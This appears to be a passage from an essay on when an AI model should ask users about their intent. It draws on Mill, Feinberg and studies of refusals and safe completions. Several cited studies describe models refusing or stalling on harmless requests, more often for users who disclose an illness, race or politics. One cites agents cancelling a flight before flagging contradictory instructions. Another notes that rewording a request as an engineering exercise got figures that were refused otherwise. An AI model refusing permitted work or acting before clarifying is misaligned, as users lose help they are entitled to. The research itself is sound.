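Newer models also have trouble holding back when they should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, so that the model should act in one but refuse or ask for clarification in the other, for example because the instructions contradicted each other. The models were right on 80.6% of the tasks that called for action, but on only 59.1% of those that called for holding back. The best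 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of the pairs.

Liu and colleagues also found that models were no more careful when an action would change something, such as a booking or a bank balance. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions made no sense. Asking at that point is of little use because the model has already made the decision that the answer could have changed.

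Asking more often doesn't by itself improve results. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) added a second model that could question the user during customer-service tasks. In one comparison, the agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with no questions. With an untrained questioner, which intervened 4.2 times per task on average, success fell slightly to 14.9%. Deng and colleagues then trained the questioner, rewarding it for how much each answer raised the probability it gave to the user's true goal. It intervened only 1.3 times per task, and success rose to 17.8%. Training the questioner instead to ask questions that another model rated as good produced worse results than asking nothing.

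Their simulated user revealed information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. If it had revealed information more freely, the questioner could have earned its reward by asking vague questions. But both versions of the simulated user told the truth, and the method requires the developer to know each user's real goal. A developer training a model to detect malice would need simulated users who lie, and would have to decide how well they lie. That decision would determine success rates like the 80% and 30% in the pest-control example.

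Deng and colleagues reward information gain, which measures how much a question reduces uncertainty about the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that this can favour questions whose answers make no difference to the task. Their method, REVOIR, instead has the model list several things the user might want, predict how the user would answer a question in each case, and estimate how good its next action would be with and without the answer. The model asks only if the estimated improvement is greater than a penalty for asking.

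REVOIR was tested on cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen, where each user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the current user's preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than a policy of always asking.

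In a separate test with ambiguous trivia questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated users correct a wrong answer. REVOIR then asked fewer questions, because answering and waiting for a correction often took less effort than asking first. Models without the method did not adapt. Giving them more time to reason made them ask less often, apparently because they used the extra time to improve their answers.

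Relying on corrections makes sense for a recipe or a trivia question, but not when the user is malicious. Someone planning a poisoning won't tell the assistant that it has misjudged them, and the assistant can't take back a useful answer. REVOIR also assumes that the assistant and the user share the same goals. The comparison between asking and acting would still apply to a user who may be malicious, but a developer would have to count the harm to other people and replace the truthful simulated user with one who sometimes lies.

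### A rule for asking

An assistant can test a question before asking it by working out how it would respond to the most convincing answer and to the least convincing one. If the two responses are the same, it should not ask the question.

An AI assistant should ask a question when the user's reply would change how it responds, even after allowing for lies, when no partial answer would serve nearly as well, and when the user can wait. It should prefer questions about the work to questions about motives, because they are harder to answer falsely and the replies help it write a better answer. A fumigator who is asked about re-entry, for example, may mention what equipment is on site, and the assistant can then tailor its advice. The more harm the assistant's answer could do, the less weight it should give to a user's fluent explanation.

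The assistant should state an assumption and answer when the request is unclear but the answer would be acceptable for everyone likely to send it. For the bleach question, it could write, "I'm assuming you want to store these safely." An honest user who meant something else can then say so. The sentence won't stop a poisoner, so the assistant must not use it to justify details it would otherwise withhold. But the assumption can shape the answer. For example, the assistant could explain which bottles to keep apart and leave out quantities.

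Asking about intent is pointless when no answer could justify helping, either because the content is too dangerous to give any unverified user or because the user has already revealed a plan to hurt someone. If a user who has threatened a flatmate asks how to fill the flatmate's bedroom with gas unnoticed, the assistant should decline straight away. Asking "What is this for?" would only suggest that some answer would get the user help, and invite them to look for it.

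## When questions are paternalistic, intrusive or unfair

A question that would improve the assistant's decision can still wrong the person who has to answer it. Suppose a user asks how long someone can go without food before it gets dangerous, and the assistant replies, "Why do you ask?" A man planning a long religious fast could call this paternalistic, because it puts the assistant in charge of a risk that is his to take. For a woman recovering from an eating disorder, the question is intrusive, because she would rather not tell a company about her illness. A dietitian might think it unfair to be suspected of starving somebody. These complaints need different answers, since promising to keep the reply private might satisfy the woman but would not address the dietitian's complaint.

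### Checking that a choice is informed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three criteria for a paternalistic act: it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented, and it is done only because the actor believes it will do them good. Interference includes imposing conditions and withholding information that the person has a right to. An assistant that answers and adds an optional question therefore barely interferes with the user, but one that withholds the answer until the user explains may well interfere.

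The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), in which a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought anyone could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river". If harm is possible but not certain, Mill would allow a warning but no force, since only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill made exceptions for children, the delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to think properly.

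The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defended a similar position, which he called soft paternalism. On this view, when people are not acting fully voluntarily, others may step in to give them information or point out flaws in their reasoning, but must respect any voluntary choice they then make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to a traveller at the bridge whom nobody can warn because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knew about the danger and, if he did, let him cross even if he meant to kill himself. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway.

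Soft paternalism permits some questions about fasting. The assistant can ask whether the user takes insulin, because a diabetic who doesn't know the danger of fasting isn't making an informed choice. This doesn't justify asking whether the fast is for religion, protest or vanity, since the answer wouldn't show whether the user understands the risk. Once the user understands it, the assistant should answer. An eating disorder is a harder case, because it casts doubt on whether the choice is voluntary, and an assistant in a text chat has little evidence about that.

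Some people dispute that an informed choice should end the matter. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Richard Arneson argues that Feinberg collected the best arguments against hard paternalism and that they all fail. Suicide is probably the most persuasive case for intervening more than Feinberg would allow. People who know they are prone to depression might agree in advance to a short intervention to check whether they were depressed at the time. That would justify a longer delay before helping a user who talks about dying than one who wants to fast for five days.

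The bridge also differs from a chat because a bystander only has to step aside, while an assistant has to supply something. Mill thought this mattered little, because if people may do something at their own risk, others must be free to advise them to do it. He hesitated only over advisers who make a living from promoting something harmful, such as the keepers of gambling houses, and he left that case open. A company that sells subscriptions to an assistant earns nothing extra when a user fasts, so Mill's doubt hardly applies to it.

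### When someone else would bear the harm

A user's plan to starve another person is no less harmful because the user's choice is informed and voluntary. Knowledge can make the user more dangerous, as it does when a poisoner understands doses. Soft paternalism therefore gives the assistant no guidance here, and the danger to the other person has to justify any question.

Mill also discussed this case, in a passage on the sale of poisons. He opposed a ban because poisons have innocent and useful purposes, and he thought requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale would make honest purchases expensive and sometimes impossible. But he was willing to make sellers ask what the poison was for and write down the answer, along with the buyer's name and address, the time and the exact quantity. A buyer without a prescription might also have to bring a witness. Mill expected such rules to be little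 trouble to honest buyers but a serious obstacle to anyone hoping to misuse the poison undetected.

The question Mill's shopkeeper asks creates evidence for later, as Form 4473 does for guns, so the shopkeeper doesn't have to decide whether the buyer's reason is good enough. Mill also warned that governments can easily abuse the power to prevent crime, because almost anything people do could be said to make some crime easier. That includes asking about chemistry, medicine or locks, so the mere possibility of misuse can't justify questioning everybody who asks about them.

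The assistant should also be honest about whose safety it is worried about. If it suspects that a user wants to drug their mother, it shouldn't say, "I just want to make sure you're safe." An innocent carer who sees through this will probably feel worse than if the assistant had asked about the mother.

### Private reasons

A question can be intrusive even if the assistant suspects nothing. Someone who asks how to stop a phone from sharing its location may be leaving a violent partner. Explaining that to the assistant would mean putting it in writing, in an account the partner might be able to open.

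Users also have reason to worry about what the assistant will do with the answer. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave AI models 176 harmless tasks under three conditions. One prompt had no personal details, another began with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes films and travel, and the third added "I have a mental health condition" to that biography. The table shows how often three models refused.

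| Model | No biography | Biography | Biography and mental health condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

More than half of the increase for Opus came from the ordinary biography. The health disclosure usually added a modest effect, and some of the differences were not statistically reliable. Still, a user who honestly answers "Why do you ask?" by mentioning depression may make the assistant less likely to help with a harmless request.

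An assistant can often avoid asking a personal question by covering each case in its answer. For example, it can explain how its advice differs for people who take insulin, and let the user work out privately which part applies. This works only for risks to the user, because someone who means to harm others will use whichever part helps them.

### Whether suspicion can wrong an innocent person

The dietitian could answer the assistant's question in five words without any harm to herself, but she objects to what the assistant seems to think of her. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it.

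Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, argues that a belief can itself wrong someone. If I conclude from your race that you are a bad tipper, I have wronged you. The usual explanation is that I have got the facts wrong, twisted them or reasoned badly. Basu's counterexample is a "supposedly rational racist" who does none of these things. Racism has shaped the world he lives in, so the evidence may support his belief, but Basu holds that the belief still wrongs the person it is about.

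A related idea, moral encroachment, is that a belief needs stronger evidence when a mistake would be morally serious. Sarah Moss, one of its main defenders, argues that statistics about a group are often not enough to justify a conclusion about one member, because we ought to keep in mind that this person may be an exception.

In Basu's *Beliefs That Wrong*, a character called Spencer raises the main objection when he asks how he could wrong anyone by believing what the evidence supports. Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, explain why this is hard to answer. Whether a belief would hurt someone has no bearing on whether it is true, so the hurt looks like the wrong kind of reason to give the belief up. If the evidence is already against the belief, the moral reason seems unnecessary. Marušić and White still think that beliefs can wrong people. David Enoch and Levi Spectre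 disagree in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"). In one of their examples, a person's partner believes that the person has started drinking again. The partner might wrong the person by leaving, or through some attitude connected with the belief, but Enoch and Spectre deny that the belief does so by itself.

A developer doesn't have to settle this debate, because an assistant acts on its assessment of a user by questioning or refusing them, and Enoch and Spectre allow that actions can wrong people. But the debate does matter for what evidence the assistant should use. Suppose members of one group were twice as likely as other people to mean harm by a certain request, at two in 10,000 instead of one. By the threshold formula, this would change whether to help or decline only if *H* were between about 5,000 and 10,000 times *B*. If *H* were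 lower, the assistant should help everyone, and if it were higher, it should decline everyone's request. Ignoring group membership would therefore make little difference in most cases, while acting on it would mean treating 9,998 of every 10,000 group members as suspects, though innocent, to catch the other two.

### How users judge refusals and questions

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,840 ratings of chatbot responses from 480 people in the United States. Each request was neutral in itself, but the researchers assigned the participant a motive for making it. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, was either compiling a light-hearted book or looking for jokes to turn into insults. The chatbot refused flatly, refused with a reason, suggested a safer topic, gave general information without usable detail, or answered in full.

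The motive made almost no difference to the ratings. People liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone malicious. General information came next, lowering ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on writing thoughtful refusals, not on detecting intent. That is good advice for keeping users satisfied, but a full answer would also satisfy someone who really meant to poison another person. None of the five responses was a question, so the study can't show whether people would rather explain themselves or settle for partial help.

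The popular partial answer also never mentioned that it left anything out. Participants judged each response once, and regular users may like such answers less. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. One woman said that blunt refusals had made her feel ashamed, but she came to prefer them because the gentler kind was "camouflaged" and harder to recognise. A safe completion should probably state what it omits.

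Another user, a man over 65, told the chatbot that a single drink now made him tired. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt "infantilized" and began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it. He also wanted an assistant clever enough to see that he wasn't trying to trick it.

Users and professionals both wanted chatbots to ask clarifying questions before refusing. One therapist considered a case in which a chatbot had refused to say where to find methamphetamine. She would have asked what the person was seeking, because a landlord might have offered to waive the rent in exchange for the drug. That answer wouldn't justify naming a dealer, but the chatbot would learn that the person needed help with housing. The man who felt infantilized accepted that some safeguards were necessary because people try to manipulate chatbots, but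 he thought most users just wanted help.

These interviews are weak evidence about how users would react to being questioned. The participants were volunteers who were mostly imagining a better conversation. The researchers had shown them six design ideas from the survey, which may have prompted some of their suggestions. On the survey's seven-point helpfulness scale, where 4 was neutral, professionals rated refusals at 4.07 and users rated them at 3.64, so neither group thought refusals were simply harmful.

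### Whether models treat users equally

An assistant that is more suspicious of some users than others will direct most of its questions at them. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, tested whether GPT-3.5 treats users differently by introducing an invented user before each request. The model refused requests for restricted information more often when the user was young, female or Asian-American. Refusals also varied with users' apparent politics. The model refused 76% of conservative requests from liberal users but only 44% of the same requests from conservatives, and it refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, at consistently high rates. The results on restricted information are less certain than those on politics, because refusal rates also differed between two sets of invented users of the same race.

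Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested three models on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the time when the user was a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.61% when it had no information about the user. The researchers checked some of its responses to less educated users and judged 43.74% of them condescending or mocking. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such rise in refusals.

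All of these models are now old, but a newer test found unequal treatment in the form of questions. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) had two small models complete 2,219 sentences taken from Wikipedia. Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Google's Gemma-3-12B seldom refused outright, but it often stalled by asking for the full prompt or more context. It did this 630 times when the user described himself as a Black man and 95 times when the user said nothing about himself.

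Gemma also stalled 848 times in total for users who called themselves White or Singaporean, so a large part of the effect came from users describing themselves at all. But it was still 7.5 percentage points more likely to fail a Black user than a White one. When the researchers wrote the instruction with features of African American English and left out the user's race, Gemma stalled only 116 times. If a developer replaced refusals with clarifying questions, the same inequality could therefore remain.

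The gaps are probably smaller in frontier models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, reports that differences between demographic groups are often much larger in small and regional models than in frontier ones. In speech models, *RedVox* (2026) found worse outcomes for non-native English speakers in six of eight cases, but most differences were negligible. Yildirim's results for Claude suggest large models can still react to what users disclose about themselves.

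### Who can give a respectable reason

An assistant that asks everybody the same question can still be unfair, because some people are much better at answering. A chemist can give "process safety review" as a reason, and a poisoner can copy that answer. Someone who injects drugs and wants to avoid an overdose has at least as good a reason as the chemist, but it sounds worse. Honest pain patients face the same difficulty at pharmacies, as do bank customers whose legitimate payments look odd.

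In the pest-control example, 990 of 9,900 honest users failed the question about re-entering a fumigated room. Suppose that a quarter of the honest users have little schooling or write in a second language, and that 25% of this group fail, compared with 5% of the rest. The overall failure rate is still 10%, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss that this group accounts for about 619 of the 990 failures, or 63%.

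Mill made a similar point about taxes on alcohol, writing that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" for people who can't afford the new price. A probing question can likewise deter users who have trouble putting their reasons into words or want to keep them private. It can also lead users to mention details they would otherwise have left out, such as an illness or where they are from, and the tests of Claude and Gemma suggest that these details can count against them.

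### Wording the question

A good question leads to a better answer and doesn't sound like an accusation. The assistant explains why it is asking and, where possible, lets the user skip the question. Here are four ways to respond to the user who asked about going without food.

| Wording | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| "Why do you want to know?" | Asks for a private motive and leaves the user to guess what the assistant suspects |
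| "Please confirm that you don't intend to harm yourself or anyone else." | Treats everyone as a suspect but stops nobody, since anyone can confirm it |
| "Have you considered speaking to a professional?" | Assumes that something is wrong and gives no information |
| "Fasting gets dangerous much sooner if you take insulin. Here is the general guidance, and if you'd like to tell me about any medicines, I can be more specific." | Answers first, explains why the detail matters and lets the user ignore the question |

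Tang and colleagues' interviewees suggested their own wordings. The man who had mentioned his drinking proposed "It seems like you're saying x. Am I right?", which treats any misunderstanding as the assistant's. The woman who disliked camouflaged refusals praised a message in the companion app Replika that it was still learning to talk about a topic. That message is kinder than blaming the user, but it is false if the developer has forbidden the topic.

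One of the clinicians tells all her patients in advance that she will have to act if she believes they are going to kill themselves. Similarly, users should be able to find out before answering an assistant's question whether staff may read their answer or the developer may pass it to the police.

When the assistant needs an answer before it can go further, it shouldn't present the question as optional. It could say to the carer who wants to crush sleeping tablets into their mother's tea: "Some tablets are dangerous when crushed. Which ones did her doctor prescribe, and does the doctor know she'd be taking them this way? I ask everyone who wants to hide medicine in a drink." The assistant would then be asking for the same facts as "Are you trying to drug your mother?" without accusing the carer. But its claim to ask everyone has to be true, and the developer can find out only by testing whether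 the model asks the same question when the carer has a different name, writes in worse English or mentions an illness.

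## Choosing a response after the user explains

The carer who wants to hide sleeping tablets in a drink might answer the assistant's question by saying that the doctor prescribed one tablet a night and agreed that it could go in the tea. The assistant can't check this with the doctor, so it has to choose a response knowing only that someone has given a plausible reason.

### What an explanation changes

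A plausible reason makes it less likely that the user means harm, though often only slightly, as in the fumigant example. The assistant may learn much more from it about what kind of help would be suitable. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then says they are taking a marketing course. A marketing student might want to know how impostors copy a public figure's style and how platforms catch them, but would have little need for a finished fake profile.

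If the assistant writes its answer for the course, a fraudster who invented the course gets less than they would from a literal answer to the original question. This lowers *H* in the threshold formula, even if the explanation is a lie. The assistant can also compare later requests with the explanation. If the student ignores the analysis and keeps asking for the profile, the assistant has reason to doubt that the course is real.

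If the user lied in the explanation, they bear most of the blame for any resulting harm, as does a straw buyer who deceives a careful gun dealer. But the threshold formula does not include blame, so the assistant should not accept a greater risk of harm just because the user would be at fault.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

OpenAI used to train its models to comply or refuse depending on the intent a request seemed to show. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how easily this went wrong. In its example, o3, one of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, received two requests for the same figures on igniting a firework compound electrically from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that opened with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". Someone building a bomb could therefore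 get the figures by wording the request as an engineering exercise.

Safe completion avoids this problem by judging the answer the model is about to give. OpenAI's policy now rules out answers that would materially lower the barrier to doing harm, so a model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not targeted instructions or troubleshooting. GPT-5, trained this way, withheld the figures even in its answer to the engineering version. It pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template without numbers. A licensed display technician loses little, because they can fill in the template from a data sheet.

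This is easier to get right than sorting users by intent, because a grader can read the answer but can't see the user's purpose. But it depends on OpenAI drawing the line between safe and dangerous detail in the right place. It also doesn't solve the problem Linder and colleagues raised, that a patient user could collect several harmless answers and combine them.

If the user states a plan to do harm, the assistant should still refuse, as under the Model Spec, even when the answer itself would pass the test.

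### The training reward

The training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a request with the relevant safety policy and writes its reasoning and an answer. It can answer directly, give a safe completion, or decline with a short reason and some alternatives. Another model throws out the unsafe examples. OpenAI then trains on the rest with the policy text removed from the request, so the model learns to apply the policy from memory.

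In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises on requests and two grading models score each answer from 0 to 1. One scores safety (*s*) and the other scores helpfulness (*h*). The reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

An answer can get a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and suggesting something safer. The table applies the formula to the firework request, using invented scores, and compares the result with averaging the two scores.

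| Answer | *h* | *s* | *h* × *s* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the figures | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Some of the figures | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Standards, data sheets and a blank template | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Averaging the scores would reward the fully dangerous answer almost as much as the flat refusal. Multiplying them reduces the dangerous answer's reward to zero, and the model does best by finding an answer that is both safe and useful.

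The safety constraint is weaker than it sounds, though, because in this example leaking some of the figures scores four times as high as a flat refusal. A model that can't find a good alternative therefore has some incentive to give a slightly unsafe answer, unless the safety grader is strict about small violations.

### Safe completion against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They tested two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, then o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. A model sorted the prompts by apparent intent, and graders scored helpfulness only for answers they had judged safe.

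| Prompts | Safety, experimental pair | Safety, GPT-5 compared with o3 | Helpfulness, experimental pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Higher | Slightly higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | 9 percentage points higher | Slightly higher |
| Malicious | About the same | 10 percentage points higher | More than 1 point higher on a four-point scale |

A model can score higher on this helpfulness scale without helping malicious users with their plans, because a flat refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2 and a useful alternative scores 3. However, the experimental model became slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor, which is what the incentive to leak a little harmful information would produce.

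When the models trained on safe completion gave unsafe answers, those answers were usually less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the experimental model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for its refusal-trained counterpart, and found the experimental model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

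OpenAI ran these tests on its own models. The experimental pair is better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, because GPT-5 is also the more capable model. The pair supports the modest claim that safe completion helps most with dual-use requests, with little loss on other requests. Later work on the idea includes *ALTSTEER* (2026), which presents a method for adding explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals without changing the decision to refuse. In the OpenAI tests, Yuan and colleagues graded one answer at a time, so they did not measure what a model does when the user comes back with a reason.

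### Whether models respond to an explanation

CarryOnBench, a test by Zheng and colleagues, measures this directly. They gave each of 398 harmful-looking requests a harmless purpose, adapted from the safe contexts in CASE-Bench. For each request, they listed the harmless information that such a user would need, about 18 items on average. A model's score is the share of these items that it provides.

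Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the user in 5,970 simulated conversations, following a script of possible replies. The user might explain the purpose of the request, ask again with the purpose included, turn to a related topic, complain, reword the request or just say "I see". Two-thirds of the conversations included at least one of the first three replies, which count as clarifications.

The 14 models provided 10.5% to 37.6% of the needed information in their first replies. When the user stated the purpose upfront, they provided 25.1% to 72.1%, so they could have given more of it in their first replies. Over conversations with clarification, they provided 37.0% to 75.2%. The table gives rounded results for seven of the models. Harmfulness scores run from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more means a reply contains prohibited content. The last column uses the worst reply in each conversation.

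| Model | First reply | Purpose stated upfront | After clarification | Harmfulness, first reply | Harmfulness, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11% | 25% | 53% | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 36% | 37% | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 46% | 50% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 68% | 66% | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 31% | 71% | 75% | 1.5 | 3.9 |
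| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 63% | 65% | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38% | 72% | 75% | 1.5 | 2.8 |

Thirteen of the models did better after clarification than when they had the purpose upfront. Zheng and colleagues conclude that accumulated context can work better than stating the purpose at once. But the comparison is uneven, because the models had an average of four replies to cover the list in conversations with clarification, and only one when the purpose came upfront. Conversations without clarification are a fairer baseline. The models covered 15.3% to 49.6% of the list in those, so explaining did help considerably.

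Zheng and colleagues describe three ways in which a model can handle clarification badly:

- **Utility lock-in:** the model hardly changes its response when the user explains. Their example is DeepSeek-V3.1, the one model that did worse than with the purpose upfront. It is an odd choice, since its score more than doubled during the conversation. Llama 4 Maverick, which finished lowest, seems a better one.
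- **Unsafe recovery:** the model becomes more helpful but also much more harmful. Qwen3-Next-80B finished with the highest score for information and the largest rise in harmfulness.
- **Repetitive recovery:** the model keeps talking but mostly repeats itself. GPT-5-mini did this more than any other model.

All 14 models became more harmful after clarification, by 0.6 to 2.4 points on a whole-number scale from 1 to 5. Some of this increase comes from counting the worst of several replies, since harmfulness also rose by 0.2 to 1.8 points without clarification. The averages stayed below 4, but four models averaged 3.9, which is possible only if at least two in five of their conversations contained a reply scoring 4 or 5. Conversations that began with a flat refusal ended up about as harmful as the rest.

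The model's next reply depended heavily on what the user said. Explaining the purpose without repeating the request raised the reply's score by 16.4 percentage points above the model's average, and its harmfulness by 0.32. Repeating the request with the purpose included raised the score by nearly as much, 14.9 points, but raised harmfulness by 0.84. Complaining or rewording the request lowered the score by 7.1 points. A message like "Hmm, let me think" lowered it by 14.9 points, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as suspicion of users who pause. A simpler explanation is that such a message gives the model nothing to answer.

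Every simulated user in CarryOnBench was honest, which limits what it can show about suspicion. A model that accepted every explanation would do well on the information score, and would lose marks for harmfulness only if its replies were themselves objectionable. A fraudster could copy the marketing student's explanation word for word and get the same reply. The test is therefore much better at identifying models that are too reluctant to help after an explanation than models that accept explanations too readily.

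### Proof in place of an explanation

A safe completion sometimes leaves out exactly what a professional needs, since someone like a virologist already knows the general facts. A truthful explanation may also sound just like a cover story, as it might have for the scientists who isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop the blood-pressure drug captopril. Anthropic says that sophisticated people who want to do harm know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, which is one reason it routes dual-use biology requests to a weaker model. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the company cut off researchers who had concealed their location and what they were working on.

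Anthropic and OpenAI place fewer restrictions on people who can prove who they are. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. OpenAI's similar scheme, Daybreak, has two.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of the work | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities |
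| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also proof of professional testing, such as accreditation | Authorised break-in tests and attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users | In-depth review in collaboration with the US government | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and adults on paid plans | Identity checks, plus a hardware security key for individuals | Fewer refusals from some models |
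| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Review of the organisation and its intended use | Fewer refusals from more models, and access to specialised ones |

OpenAI's identity check for individuals includes government ID and the kind of "know your customer" screening banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

In biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for organisations whose proposed research fits their institution's mission. GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for the life sciences, requires separate approval. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* limits applications to organisations with a business agreement and labs at US universities. Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists covers its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

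These rules shut out many honest people. A security researcher working alone can't apply for the higher tiers at either company, so they can't normally get reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. An independent biologist has no route into OpenAI's biology programmes. OpenAI excludes applicants under 18 and people in some regions from individual Daybreak access. Its support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or give details about it. OpenAI also removed some approved users because of a fault in its verification process and told them to reapply.

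Anthropic rejects some organisations whose identity is not in doubt. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* mentions an applicant's legal environment and greater caution towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic and OpenAI can also reach different decisions about the same person. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports that Anthropic approved them instantly while OpenAI kept rejecting their individual application.

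Verifying a user's identity does not show what they will do with the answer. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". OpenAI and Anthropic therefore attach conditions to access. Anthropic normally keeps the data of everyone in its cybersecurity programme to look for misuse, and in every tier it bans requests with a stated malicious intent. An assistant should refuse a penetration tester who announces a plan to extort a client, just as it would refuse anyone else.

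Verification also shifts liability for a lie to the customer. Under OpenAI's biology terms, giving false information on the application is a serious breach of contract. The customer must also cover third-party claims against OpenAI when someone violates the terms while using the approved access.

### One request, from a good explanation to a bad one

Suppose a user asks, "How do I get into a locked phone?" People who ask this include owners who have forgotten their passcode, bereaved relatives, thieves and jealous partners. The table shows how the assistant could respond as the user's explanation becomes more specific.

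| What the user says | What the assistant adds |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | How an owner can recover the account, or erase the phone and start again |
| "It was my dad's." | The fact that phone makers have procedures for relatives |
| "He died last week and I want his photos for the funeral." | How those procedures work, and a suggestion to ask relatives for shared albums |
| "I'm his executor and I've got the death certificate." | A draft letter to the manufacturer and a list of the papers to send |

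The assistant believes a little more of the user's story at each step, but it takes almost no extra risk, because the new help is useful only if the story is true. The manufacturer will ask for the death certificate before it releases anything, so a thief with a stolen phone gains nothing from a well-written letter. When an assistant can't check an explanation, it can often direct the user to somebody who can.

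None of these explanations justifies giving a technical method for breaking the lock, because it would work just as well on a stolen phone. The executor may say that the manufacturer takes weeks and the funeral is on Friday. This is probably true, and the assistant should sympathise but still withhold the method. A forensic examiner who needs such a method for work should use verified access or specialist tools.

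If the user first says that the father died last week and later says it was "a couple of weeks ago", the assistant should ignore the discrepancy. Grieving people lose track of dates, and nearly everyone who tells a story over ten messages gets something wrong.

But if the user then writes, "He can't find out I've been in it," the assistant should stop helping with the phone. The remark suggests that the owner is alive, which contradicts the one fact that justified the help. There could be an innocent reason, such as a brother who now keeps the phone. The assistant can say that it won't help anyone get into a phone behind its owner's back, and let the user clear up the confusion. It shouldn't suggest an explanation that would have worked. If the user does clear things up, the assistant can return to the manufacturer's procedure, which was safe to explain anyway.

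Suppose a user who first said the locked phone belonged to their dead father now replies, "Fine, it's my daughter's. She's nine and I'm worried about who she's talking to." This would be an ordinary request from a parent if it had come first, but it deserves much less trust as a second story, because liars try new stories when the old ones fail. If 1% of the people who reach this point mean harm, and 20% of them switch stories compared with 1% of honest users, the switch raises the probability that the user means harm to about 17%. The assistant should not help with the locked phone, but it can still describe parental controls for a child's account that the parent already manages, since these are of little use to anybody else.

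If the user finally says that they want to read a girlfriend's messages and punish her for them, the assistant should decline to help with anything related to the phone, including the account recovery steps it would have given a stranger at the start. The user can still open a new chat and start with the story about the daughter, and an assistant with no memory across chats would believe it.

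## What banks' duty to report suspicion has produced

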